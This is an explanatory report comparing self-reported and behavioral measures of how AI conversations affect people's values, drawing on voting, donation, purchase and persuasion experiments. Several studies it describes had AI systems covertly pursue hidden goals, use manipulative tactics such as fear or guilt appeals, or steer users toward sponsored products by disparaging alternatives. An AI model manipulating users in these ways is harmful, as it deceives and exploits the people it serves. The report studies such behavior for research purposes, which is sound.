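Suppose true turnout is 60 percent and 35 percent of nonvoters claim to have voted, so reported turnout is 74 percent. An AI that raises true turnout by two points raises reported turnout by only 1.3 points, because some of the new voters would have claimed to have voted anyway. Now suppose the AI has no effect on turnout but makes voting seem more important, so that 40 percent of nonvoters claim to have voted. Reported turnout rises by two points.

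Asking people whether they encountered a message adds a second source of error. Before the 2002 US elections, Vavreck (2008), in *The Exaggerated Effects of Advertising on Turnout*, showed a nonpartisan advertisement encouraging people to vote to a random subset of about 1,500 people, on their own televisions. The advertisement's effect on recorded votes was very different from the effect estimated from what people remembered seeing and doing, because errors in the two kinds of memory were correlated. A study of AI should likewise rely on records of who talked with the AI and who voted.

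### Clicks and votes on Facebook

The largest comparison of announced and recorded voting comes from *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012). On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, about 60 million adult Facebook users saw a message encouraging them to vote. It included a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already pressed the button. About 611,000 other users saw the message without the pictures, and about 613,000 saw no message.

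Adding friends' pictures to the message raised the share of users who pressed the button from 17.96 to 20.04 percent, or by 2.08 percentage points. Bond and colleagues also matched 6.3 million users to public voting records and found that the pictures raised turnout among them by 0.39 points. Counting clicks as votes would have made the effect look more than five times as large as it was. The message without pictures had no measurable effect on turnout.

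Pressing the button told a user's friends that the user had voted, so Bond and colleagues treat it as self-expression, which depends partly on how much someone wants to be seen as a voter. Four in five users who saw the button never pressed it, and many of them must have voted. Some of the extra clicks may therefore have come from people who had voted but would not have announced it without the pictures.

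Messages sent to a user's friends also affected clicks and votes differently. When an ordinary Facebook friend received the message with pictures, the user became slightly more likely to press the button but no more likely to vote. When a close friend received it, the user became more likely to do both.

*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a second experiment, from the 2012 presidential election. Among 15 million users matched to voting records, messages on Facebook raised turnout by an estimated 0.24 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). This estimate adjusts for whether each person had voted in 2010. Without the adjustment, it was 0.17 points and could have been due to chance.

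Experiments of ordinary size cannot detect effects this small. If about 60 percent of people vote, a researcher needs roughly 235,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase of 0.4 points. With 1,150 people in each group, the increase would have to be about 5.7 points for the same chance of detection. Data on past voting can help a study detect smaller effects, and a conversation with an AI may influence people more than a Facebook banner does. Still, a study of two thousand people could find no effect on turnout even if the AI had an effect large enough to matter in a close election. The same limit applies to Chmel and colleagues' experiment with social media creators, which found no detectable effect on official turnout among fewer than 5,000 people.

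### The secret ballot

Turnout records can show that Ruth voted, but not whether she voted for a candidate who promised to ban cages. Researchers who want to know whether an AI changed someone's choice of candidate usually have to ask. Higher turnout may also reflect mobilization, getting people to act on a view they already hold, rather than a change in values.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied AI persuasion before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates on a 0–100 scale and described what mattered most to them in the election. All of them then had a short conversation with an AI that argued for one of the two candidates, and rated their preference again. The results are therefore differences between people who heard opposite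 sides.

| Election | Participants | Difference in candidate preference (0–100 scale) | Difference in the share who said they would vote for each side (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025, first round | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The AI that produced the effects in Canada and Poland was free to use facts. When Lin and colleagues told it to avoid facts, the difference in preference shrank to about 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland. This fits the evidence that AI conversations change attitudes mainly by changing beliefs.

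All these outcomes are self-reports. Participants said how they would vote if the election were held that day and rated how likely they were to vote. Americans who talked with an AI that favored their own candidate rated their likelihood of voting about two points higher than those who talked with the opposing AI. Half of the Americans had put their chance of voting at 100 percent before the conversation, so their ratings could not rise. People also tend to overestimate how likely they are to vote, as UnHerd (2024) found when it compared the stated intentions of 60,000 Americans in 2020 with the voter file.

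Official turnout records would have been better evidence of mobilization, but they would not have shown whether people's values had changed. The researchers had instructed the AI to encourage its candidate's supporters to vote, so supporters could have voted simply because the AI asked them to.

In the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), as the manuscript was then called, a referee noted that the study did not measure real behavior such as turnout or donations. About 34 percent of the American effect, or roughly one point on the scale, remained after 41 days. Lin and colleagues calculated this figure from how much of each person's initial change remained, which is not quite the same as comparing the two groups again. The results are good evidence that an AI can change which candidate people say they prefer, but Nature Asia (2025) cautions that they may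 not carry over to real political environments.

Lin and colleagues also studied a proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, on which Massachusetts voted in 2024. Votes on one issue are easier to connect with particular values than votes for candidates. Among 193 people without strong views, those who talked with an AI in favor of the proposal were afterward 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked with an AI against it. The difference was 8.9 points for legalizing drugs in general and a statistically insignificant 2.6 points for cannabis. If the AI had made people care more about personal freedom, support for legal cannabis should have changed too. People may have more settled opinions about cannabis, which was already legal in Massachusetts, but the pattern fits a change in beliefs about psychedelics better than a change in a broad value.

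A researcher can partly get around the secret ballot by randomizing places instead of people. In a 2011 mayoral race in the Italian city of Arezzo, Kendall, Nannicini and Trebbi randomly assigned precincts to different campaign messages and compared the official vote counts. A campaign could do the same with chatbots, but it would need many precincts and would learn nothing about any one voter. Some US states also record party registration and which party's primary a person voted in, so a researcher can see when someone switches party. But a party stands for many things, so even a switch would be weak evidence of how much Ruth cares about hens.

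### Donating: what people say they would give

Donors can choose a particular cause, and a researcher can make the donations for them as part of a study. But many studies only ask people how much they would give. People tend to state larger amounts when they won't have to give the money, a tendency economists call hypothetical bias.

Studies disagree about how much people overstate what they would pay or give. List and Gallet combined 29 experimental studies in 2001 and found that people overstated these amounts by a factor of about three. Murphy and colleagues analyzed 28 studies in 2005 and found a median ratio of hypothetical to real amounts of only 1.35, though the average was much higher because a few studies found very large differences. List and Gallet also found more exaggeration for public goods, such as protecting a forest, than for things people buy for themselves. Gifts to charity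 are more like payments for public goods.

If people in both groups exaggerate by the same proportion, the researcher can still estimate the percentage effect. Suppose people would really give $4 without talking to an AI and $5 after talking to it, and everyone exaggerates by half. They will say $6 and $7.50, which is the same 25 percent increase as in their real gifts. But a moving conversation could also change how much people exaggerate. If real gifts stay at $4 and people who have talked to the AI nearly double that amount when they answer, they will also say $7.50.

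Research on AI fundraising often presents its results as intentions. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking* describes three studies of "donation intentions", in which an AI or a human fundraiser told a story in the first or third person. In the first study, 345 people read about a fictional girl with a serious illness. The measure was stronger than a stated intention because participants could keep or give away 100 tokens, which the researchers later converted into real money. When the fundraiser was an AI, participants gave an average of 69.8 tokens after a first-person story and 44.8 after a third-person one. When the fundraiser was human, they gave 50.2 after a first-person story and 74.7 after a third-person one.

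The way the fundraiser told the story changed the average gift by about 25 tokens, though it is very unlikely that participants cared much more about sick children in one condition than in another. A gift made immediately after an appeal therefore measures the effect of the appeal at least as much as the donor's values. A study that records only how willing people say they are to give has the same problem, and is also subject to hypothetical bias.

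### Whose money, and which cause?

A real donation can also be weak evidence if it is too easy to make. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared charity posts written by GPT-4.5 with posts written by people, in two experiments with 658 and 642 participants. Each participant read six posts for different charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. GPT-4.5's posts raised more money, though the absolute differences were small. The researchers promised to carry out the donations, so the gifts were real, but participants could give up at most ten cents, which they had only just been promised.

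People are less generous with money they have earned. Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren showed this in 2002 with the dictator game, in which one participant decides how much money to share with another. When the researchers gave participants the money, fewer than one in five kept all of it. When participants had earned it by answering test questions, most kept all of it, and nearly all did when their choice was also anonymous. People might give more to a charity than to another participant, but the experiment suggests that earning the money and choosing anonymously both greatly reduce giving. A study of AI could have participants earn the money in an earlier task, or ask them to donate their own money and have the charity confirm the gifts. Few people may donate their own money, so the second design would need a large sample.

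A larger gift to an animal charity may mean that someone cares more about animals, or that they have become more generous in general. A researcher can separate these possibilities by offering several charities to give to. Suppose Ruth has earned $20, keeps $12 and gives $4 each to an animal sanctuary and a food bank. If she later gives $6 to each, she has become more generous, but animals still receive half of her gifts. If she later gives $2 to the sanctuary and $6 to the food bank, she still gives $8 in total, but the share for animals has fallen from 50 to 25 percent.

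Caffier and colleagues could not make this comparison in their first experiment, because all six charities funded cancer research. Chmel and colleagues' donation task came closer, because its organizations had different politics and participants had to give all of the money away, so everyone chose between causes. When people may keep the money, those who give nothing have no share to compare. Leaving them out can bias the result if the AI changed who gives.

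Offering two or three charities for each cause also helps. If an AI convinced Ruth that the sanctuary wastes its money, she could then move her gift to a better-run animal charity. The researcher needs to know about her other gifts too. If she already sends $50 a month to a sanctuary, she may give the study's money to the food bank because she thinks she already gives enough to animals.

### Buying: reports and receipts

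People buy food far more often than they vote or donate, and shops record these purchases. Meat is a useful case because researchers have measured both what people say they eat and what they buy.

Studies that ask people what they ate depend on their memory and honesty. People who have just heard that eating meat is wrong have a reason to report eating less of it than they did. In 2021, Mathur and other researchers reviewed 100 studies of appeals to animal welfare. On average, the appeals made people 22 percent more likely to intend, report or show low meat consumption, but little of this evidence came from directly observing what people ate.

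Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer observed purchases in an experiment published in 2020. They assigned 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Students read an article, could watch a video and then joined a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43 percent of those who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 percent of those who had studied charitable giving. The researchers also obtained more than 13,000 campus food receipts from nearly 500 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52 percent in the other group.

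Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante published a similar experiment the same year, using meal records from a college's dining halls. Some students heard a 50-minute talk on how meat contributes to climate change and on the health benefits of eating less of it. Their probability of buying a meal with meat fell by 4.6 percentage points relative to students who had not heard the talk. A follow-up in 2023 found a reduction of 5.6 points that showed no sign of reversing over three years.

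The two studies with purchase records found a change, while the documentary experiments by Mathur and colleagues, which relied on reported eating, did not. These results are a reason to doubt that behavior is always harder to change than answers, as people often assume. But the studies also differed in more than their measures. The students had a class or a talk instead of a 20-minute film, and they chose their meals at places where an alternative to meat was probably available.

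Most attempts to reduce meat eating achieve little. Across 112 interventions and about 87,000 people, Green and colleagues found an average effect of 0.07 SD, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.12. Attempts to reduce only red and processed meat had a larger effect, 0.25 SD, but Green and colleagues could not tell whether people ate less meat overall or switched to other animal products.

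Meat purchases fell both among the philosophy students, who had discussed the ethics of eating meat, and among the students at the talk, who had heard about the climate and their health. If Ruth's assistant had talked with her about all of these things, a drop in her meat purchases would not show which of them she had come to care about more. What she buys instead would be more informative. Concern for the climate would give her a reason to replace beef with chicken, because producing beef causes far higher emissions, but concern for farm animals would give her a reason not to, because it takes many more chickens to provide the same amount of meat.

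### Price, habit and other people's dinners

Price changes can easily produce effects as large as those in the student experiments. In 2010, Andreyeva, Long and Brownell reviewed American studies of food prices and found that a 10 percent rise in the price of beef reduces purchases by about 7.5 percent. The drop from 52 to 45 percent among the philosophy students is a relative fall of about 13 percent. By the review's estimate, an 18 percent rise in the price of beef would reduce purchases by as much. To interpret Ruth's receipts without a comparison group, the board would need the shop's prices and some idea of whether her income had changed.

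Habit can hide a change in values, so the most useful purchases to observe are those made when a routine breaks, for example when the usual product sells out, the price difference between products widens or the person starts using another shop. Researchers can try to create such occasions. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer gave students food vouchers, but too few students used them to show an effect.

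A grocery receipt usually covers a whole household. If Ruth's daughter moves back home and refuses to eat meat, the family may buy less of it even though Ruth's values haven't changed. Or Ruth might stop eating meat but keep buying it for her husband. Campus meal records avoid most of this problem because students generally buy their own lunch. A researcher could ask a household who each item was for, but the answers would be self-reports. And if an AI assistant placed the order, the receipt may be weak evidence of the values of anyone in the house.

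A researcher who sells the eggs can control several of these influences. Ruth would choose between a free-range box and an ordinary one at a series of price differences, from nothing to $2 in steps of 20 cents. The researcher would draw one of the differences at random and sell her the box she had chosen at that difference. Her choices cannot affect which difference is drawn, so she does best by choosing the box she wants each time. If she takes the free-range box up to a difference of $1 before months of talking with an assistant and only up to 40 cents afterwards, the shop's prices and her standing order cannot explain the change. A drop in income or a new belief about how the hens live still could. She would also know that someone was studying her, which could affect her choices.

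### The three acts compared

For a question like the board's, purchases come closest to meeting all the criteria, provided that Ruth chose the products herself and they differ mainly in how the animals lived. Her voting record would be almost no help. Dividing a donation among causes shows more clearly which value has changed, but it is harder to repeat without revealing the purpose.

| Criterion | Voting | Donating | Buying |
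|---|---|---|---|
| Real stakes | Time and effort, though one vote rarely decides an election | Strong with earned or personal money, weak with money just received | The price difference, paid again with each purchase |
| Observed rather than reported | Turnout is recorded in many US states, individual choices never | Yes, if the researcher or charity confirms the gift | Yes, with receipts or meal-card records |
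| Private | The choice is secret, but turnout is public | Only if nobody can link the gift to the donor | Mostly, apart from people in the same household |
| Not the act the AI asked for | Often fails, because a political AI may urge people to vote | Fails for gifts made in response to an AI's appeal | Passes if the AI did not recommend the product |
| Repeatable | Every year or two | Every few weeks at most | Several times a week |
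| Tied to one value | Weak, except in votes on a single issue | Strong when people divide money among causes | Weak for meat in general, stronger for products that differ in one respect |

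## Experiments that measured both answers and actions

Researchers can only find out whether an AI changes people's answers and actions together by measuring both in the same people. Several teams tried this in 2026.

The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 14,779 adults in the UK, are the best-known attempt to measure both attitudes and actions. The AI persuaded many more people to sign, but the instructions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The researchers conclude that studies of attitudes may be a poor guide to how AI affects behavior. If they are right, the board could not predict from surveys alone what Ruth will do after months with an assistant.

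### Signatures, donations and clicks

Each of the two studies used eight real petitions, on subjects such as voting reform, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs. Participants rated their support for one petition and for the organization behind it on seven-point scales. About four in five then talked with an AI that tried to get their signature, and the rest talked with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. Afterwards, everyone rated both the petition and the organization again and could sign the petition.

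In the first study, with 8,000 participants, the AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points. Participants could also help the organization in other ways:

- They could donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4. The AI raised the donated share by 4.9 percentage points, or about 8p.
- They could click on the screen up to 100 times, and each click earned the organization 3p. The AI added 2.3 clicks, but this effect was no longer statistically significant without the child poverty petition.
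- They could redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. The AI made them 11.3 points more likely to leave it with the organization.

These outcomes were measured on different scales, but the AI seems to have had its largest effects on acts that required little sacrifice from participants. They gave up nothing by leaving the money where it was, and signing meant giving a name and an email address and getting some unwanted mail.

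The second study, with 9,950 participants, compared eight persuasion strategies. On average, the strategies raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 19.7 percentage points and the share who directed 25p to the organization by 6.1 points. They also raised support for the petition by 0.15 SD and support for the organization by 0.18 SD.

### Whether the same strategies work for both

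Hackenburg and colleagues then asked whether the conditions that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. Across the first study's 15 conditions, which combined five AI models with three kinds of instruction, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second study, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero, and the researchers describe the two effects as uncorrelated.

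That description is too strong for so few conditions. A standard way to put an approximate 95 percent interval around a correlation r from n conditions is to convert it to another scale:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

For the second study, z is 0.18 and its standard error is 1/√5, or 0.45. The interval for z runs from −0.69 to 1.06, which converts to correlations from −0.60 to 0.79. For the first study, the interval for the correlation runs from −0.47 to 0.55. Both intervals include zero, but also 0.5, a correlation high enough to make attitudes a useful guide to behavior. A study would need about 29 conditions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

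Random error in the effects themselves also pulls the correlation toward zero. In the second study, the test for differences in signing between strategies gave a value of 22.4, and chance alone would produce about 7, so about 31 percent (7/22.4) of the variation between strategies is probably noise. Even if the researchers had measured the effects on attitudes perfectly, this noise would make a true correlation of 0.5 look like about 0.4.

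The correlation also compares strategies, so it doesn't directly measure whether the individuals who became more favorable were the ones who signed. That could have been true under every strategy, and the correlation between strategies would still be close to zero if they all worked about equally well.

The results for information are better evidence that attitudes and signing respond to different things. In the first study, telling the AI to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200. The effects on signing were almost the same, at about 12 and 13 points. In the second study, the information strategy did best on attitudes and worst on signing:

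| Strategy | Effect on signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The AI could combine any of the techniques | 23.7 |
| Helping people plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Leading people through increasingly specific commitments | 20.6 |
| Supplying facts about the issue | 16.2 |

These comparisons rest on about a thousand randomly assigned people per strategy, so they avoid the weakness of a correlation across eight points. They still don't show that information fails to affect behavior, because the information strategy produced about four-fifths as many extra signatures as the average strategy.

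Participants also rated how much they had learned. Across the eight strategies in the second study, this rating correlated at 0.85 with a strategy's effect on attitudes (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.97) and at −0.16 with its effect on signing (−0.78 to 0.61). The first correlation is clearly above zero, but the second could be positive or negative.

### What a signature shows

More favorable attitudes probably explain only a minority of the extra signatures. Suppose people sign once their support passes some threshold, and support follows a bell curve. Raising everyone's support by 0.15 SD would then move at most about 6 in 100 people past the threshold, wherever it lies, but signing rose by almost 20 in 100.

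In exploratory analyses by Hackenburg and colleagues, attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among people who had. Supporters had less room to raise their ratings, but a further check suggested that this did not explain the pattern. These results suggest that the attitude change did not come mainly from people already close to signing, which could have allowed the same average change to produce more signatures.

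Suppose Ruth and Omar both receive the petition about mother pigs. Ruth already gives it the highest rating but rarely signs anything, and the AI persuades her to sign. Omar's rating rises from 3 to 4, but he doesn't sign. On average, the AI has raised both support and signing, although neither person changed on both measures. Ruth acted on a view she already held, and Omar may only have learned how some farms keep mother pigs.

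The researchers had also told the AI to get the signature without revealing that it was trying to persuade. Some participants may simply have complied. Some strategies were designed to turn agreement into action, for instance by having people say when they would act or make a series of small pledges. These techniques can work on someone whose values don't change.

The donations are slightly better evidence, because the AI's task was to get a signature rather than money. But participants gave to the organization they had just been discussing, from a bonus they had just received, and some may have wanted to be consistent after signing its petition.

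Hackenburg and colleagues give a similar account. They think information can change minds, but getting people to act may require other techniques, and they connect this to political science's distinction between persuasion and mobilization. They also point out that participants were paid to talk with the AI, that it may be hard to hold people's attention for so long elsewhere, and that the acts required little of them. The results may not extend to decisions about vaccination or diet.

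### Beliefs and commitments in three domains

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, looked for the same kind of divergence across different topics. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, and placed themselves on a 0–100 scale between two options. About a third then talked with an AI that had a hidden goal of moving them toward one option and was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another third talked with an AI that had the same hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive. The rest read cards that also favored one option.

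After giving their final position, participants could make two commitments. One was in principle, such as signing an anonymous petition or agreeing to consult an adviser. The other involved money. They could give part of a bonus to a campaign group, stake a bonus on their chosen investment, or give up some of a bonus for a trial of their chosen supplement.

The table compares the cards with the AI that had instructions to manipulate. "Changed sides" covers only people who started on the side opposite the one they heard argued.

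| Domain | Changed sides (AI / cards) | Commitment in principle (AI / cards) | Commitment of money (AI / cards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% / 31% | 40% / 34% | 15% / 12% |
| Finance | 65% / 35% | 20% / 17% | 62% / 52% |
| Health | 55% / 46% | 21% / 20% | 11% / 10% |

In public policy, the AI significantly increased petition signing but not donations. In finance, it increased investment but not requests for an adviser. In health, more people changed sides after talking with the AI, but neither of the two commitments measured rose significantly.

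The health result suggests that the AI changed beliefs without changing behavior, but the data are not decisive. The AI multiplied the odds of changing sides by 1.42 (95 percent interval 1.11 to 1.82) and the odds of paying for a trial by 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53). These intervals overlap so much that the effect on spending could have been as large as the effect on beliefs.

The two outcomes also cover different people. Fewer than half of the health participants started on the opposite side from the AI, so a nine-point difference among them is about four people in every hundred overall. Among the others, the AI was no better than the cards at strengthening their existing view. Since the AI changed so few people's preferences, a large effect on commitments would have been surprising.

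The results also depended on the comparison group, which read cards. Akbulut and colleagues found that the cards were unusually persuasive on health, perhaps because they looked like reviews from a focus group. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less helpful on that topic. Comparing AI users with a group that read nothing persuasive would have shown the AI's full effect on both beliefs and commitments.

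### When the act depends on the answer

The commitments have a further limitation, because the researchers always offered a petition that matched the position a participant had just stated. Suppose a woman opposes live facial recognition by the police and would sign a petition against it. The AI convinces her to support it, and she then signs a petition in favor. A count of all signatures would not show that her behavior had reversed, because she would have signed a petition in either case.

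Akbulut and colleagues also describe the outcome as signing a petition aligned with the AI's goal. A count of only those petitions would include her new signature. But people who still disagreed with the AI never received that petition, so the behavioral measure would partly repeat the belief measure.

The supplement trial has the same problem. Participants could pay for whichever supplement they preferred at the end, and someone whose preference the AI had changed had no obvious reason to spend more than before. The researchers could have avoided this by offering everyone both petitions, or both supplements, and recording which one they chose.

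The campaign groups that participants could donate to were also fictitious, and participants could not leave the browser window to look them up. This kept existing loyalties out of the experiment. But it also meant that Ruth would have to judge an animal charity from two or three sentences, when she might already know whether a real one spends its money well. She might care about the cause but keep her bonus because she distrusted the group. Participants who suspected that the group did not exist would have treated the donation as hypothetical.

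Participants in India were more likely than those in the UK and US to make commitments about policy and health, even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. These figures combine the AI groups with the card readers, so the difference may come from how people in each country respond to such requests or use a rating scale. A researcher comparing self-reports with behavior across countries could easily mistake this difference for an effect of AI.

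None of these outcomes is strong evidence about values. People invest more when they expect a higher return, and they choose a different supplement when they hear that it works faster, even if their values stay the same. The policy questions came closer to measuring values, but they still measured attitudes.

### Raising money for Save the Children

The fundraising experiment in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared human and AI persuaders making the same request for a real charity. The humans were 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve.

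Of the 2,888 participants, 1,528 talked with the AI, 1,019 with a canvasser and 341 with an AI about a non-political topic. All the conversations were in text, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human. Afterwards they could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

| Comparison | Difference in average donation from the £1 bonus | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI and neutral conversation | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
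| Canvassers and neutral conversation | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |
| AI and canvassers | 14.7p | 11.3p to 18.1p |

The AI persuaded a larger share of people to donate than the canvassers did, by 6.0 percentage points, and its donors also gave more. Both the AI and the canvassers asked for a donation, so being asked cannot explain the difference, but the AI may still have been better at getting people to comply.

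The self-reports in this experiment were mainly about the conversation. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that they were asked about, including emotional appeal, help with making a plan and information about impact. The researchers caution that people who felt convinced may have rated their partner higher on everything. A high rating for the AI doesn't show whether a participant came to care more about children, since facts about what a pound can buy could raise donations without any such change.

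About four and a half months later, the researchers invited the same people back and gave them another £1. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. If the conversations had made people care much more about the charity's work, some of the effect should have remained.

In three earlier experiments on policy attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points after five to ten months, about 14 percent of the original effect. The follow-up on generosity is too imprecise to show whether changes in attitudes last longer than changes in generosity. If the AI had kept the same share of its 14.7p lead over the canvassers, about 2p would have remained. The follow-up estimate was 1.4p, with an interval from −2.2p to 5.0p, which is consistent with both a 2p lead and no lead.

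### Choosing a book

What people buy can change a lot while their enthusiasm for it stays the same. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalog in which a random fifth of the books were marked as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, 26.8 percent did, which was not a significant increase. When the chatbot tried to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2 percent did.

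Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant differences between conditions. People who had used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to say they would read it.

Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates at which people kept their books as a sign of genuine conviction. They argue that if people had only gone along with the chatbot, more of them would have taken the dollar. The argument has some force, but about two-thirds of participants took the dollar, so most didn't want their book very much, whoever had suggested it. People can follow a recommendation because the books are unfamiliar and seem equally good. With about 400 people in each condition, the study could also have missed a difference of several percentage points in how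 many kept their book.

After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book fell by about five points in the groups that had talked with a persuasive chatbot, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. The five-point drop is a net loss of roughly one in seven of the people who had kept their book. For those people, the choice seems to have depended partly on trusting the chatbot.

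The chatbots wrote longer descriptions of sponsored books and added more caveats to the others. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had been dismissive of the alternatives. If Ruth's assistant described free-range eggs as grudgingly, she might buy other eggs because she had heard less about the free-range ones.

### Choices that nobody had to live with

Some studies use the word "behavior" for choices without real consequences, which are close to stated intentions. In *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), Americans chose between products in four pairs shown on a screen. The two products in each pair had the same price but different amounts of packaging, and nobody bought or received anything.

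The 576 participants talked with one of four avatars (a beluga whale, likenesses of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman), typed to a chatbot, or had no conversation. All four avatars raised the number of low-packaging choices, by 0.40 to 0.61 out of four compared with no conversation. The text chatbot had no effect. The group without a conversation also made 0.57 more such choices the second time they did the task, so repeating the task produced a large change by itself.

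Only the whale significantly raised scores on a scale that Kelly Haws and colleagues designed to measure how much people value protecting the environment when they shop. The difference was 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. None of the conversations changed how much of a bonus people pledged to a climate cause or how willing they said they were to share information about the climate.

Two months later, 287 participants returned. Those assigned to the whale still made 0.66 more low-packaging choices than the group without a conversation, but the difference on the environmental scale was no longer significant (0.29 points, interval −0.04 to 0.62). Participants could have talked with their avatar again between the two surveys, so the later result does not show how long the effect of one conversation lasts. A demand effect is also plausible, because the whale had talked about its damaged home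 just before people answered the environmental questions. Still, this experiment comes closer than the others to measuring a value directly.

People's answers and donations can also seem to change in opposite directions. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people talk with a chatbot that raised money for a fictional wildlife charity. Those who talked with a pessimistic chatbot felt less affinity for the cause and trusted the chatbot less, yet tended to give the charity more. But participants were dividing a virtual €10 between this charity and one they already preferred, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do with their own money.

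In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people considered imagined financial or emotional problems with an AI's help. In the emotional scenarios, participants moved to a harmful option in 42.3 percent of cases after talking with a covertly manipulative AI, compared with 12.8 percent after talking with a neutral one. Their ratings of the options moved in the same direction. Both the choices and the ratings were self-reports about imagined situations, so the agreement between them is weak evidence of how people would really behave.

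### Results compared

| Study | Self-report result | Behavioral result | Does either show a change in values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Support rose by 0.15 SD for petitions and 0.18 SD for organizations in the second study | Signing rose by 12.8 and 19.7 points, with smaller effects on giving | No. The AI asked for the signature, and signing rose mainly among existing supporters |
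| Akbulut and colleagues | More people changed sides in all three domains when the AI had instructions to manipulate | Petition signing and investment rose, but health commitments did not rise detectably | No. New beliefs could explain the changes, and the commitments depended on people's final answers |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, fundraising | Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on every way of encouraging donations | The AI raised donations by 21.3p and canvassers by 6.6p, with no detectable effect months later | No. Facts about impact or compliance could explain the donations |
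| Salvi and colleagues | No increase in how well people thought the book suited them | 61.2 percent chose a sponsored book with a persuasive chatbot and 22.4 percent with search, but keeping rates were similar | No. People chose among unfamiliar books after one-sided descriptions |
| Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn | Simulated green choices rose with all avatars, and environmental concern rose with the whale | None, because nobody bought anything | Possibly for the whale at first, but a demand effect is plausible and the later difference in concern is uncertain |
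| Genç and colleagues | Pessimistic chatbots reduced affinity for the cause, but people tended to allocate more virtual money to it | None with real money | No. The answers point in different directions |
| Sabour and colleagues | Ratings and hypothetical choices moved toward harmful options | None | No. The AI could have changed what people believed about the options |

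## Interpreting a disagreement between answers and actions

Several of these experiments found a clear effect on either self-reports or behavior, but little or no effect on the other. The two results may not conflict, because the same change in a person can shift their survey answers a lot while barely affecting their actions. Social psychologists have debated such gaps since the 1930s, and much of what they worked out applies to studies of AI.

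### An old puzzle

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere traveled across the United States with a Chinese couple, at a time when prejudice against Asians was widespread. They visited 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one refused to serve them. Six months later LaPiere wrote to the same places and asked whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

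Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, call it a misreading to present this as a gap between attitudes and behavior, as many textbooks do. LaPiere thought of an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, and he complained that a questionnaire had failed to measure it. Someone else could just as well say that the letters revealed the owners' prejudice, which good manners or the wish for a paying guest hid at the front desk.

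In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies of attitudes and behavior, on subjects including race relations, jobs and breastfeeding. Schwarz (2007) calls the explanatory power of attitudes in Wicker's review "less than impressive". A few studies found correlations as high as 0.60, but most correlations were low and some were close to zero. Even a correlation of 0.30 means that attitudes account for only 9 percent of the variation in what people do.

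Later reviews found a stronger relationship between attitudes and behavior. Stephen Kraus combined 88 studies in 1995 and found an average correlation of 0.38. Intentions predict behavior better, with an average correlation of 0.53 across 422 studies that Paschal Sheeran summarized in 2002. The review *Attitudes and behavior* concludes that the relationship is strong enough to matter, but that answers cannot serve as "mechanical substitutes" for measures of behavior, and this still seems right.

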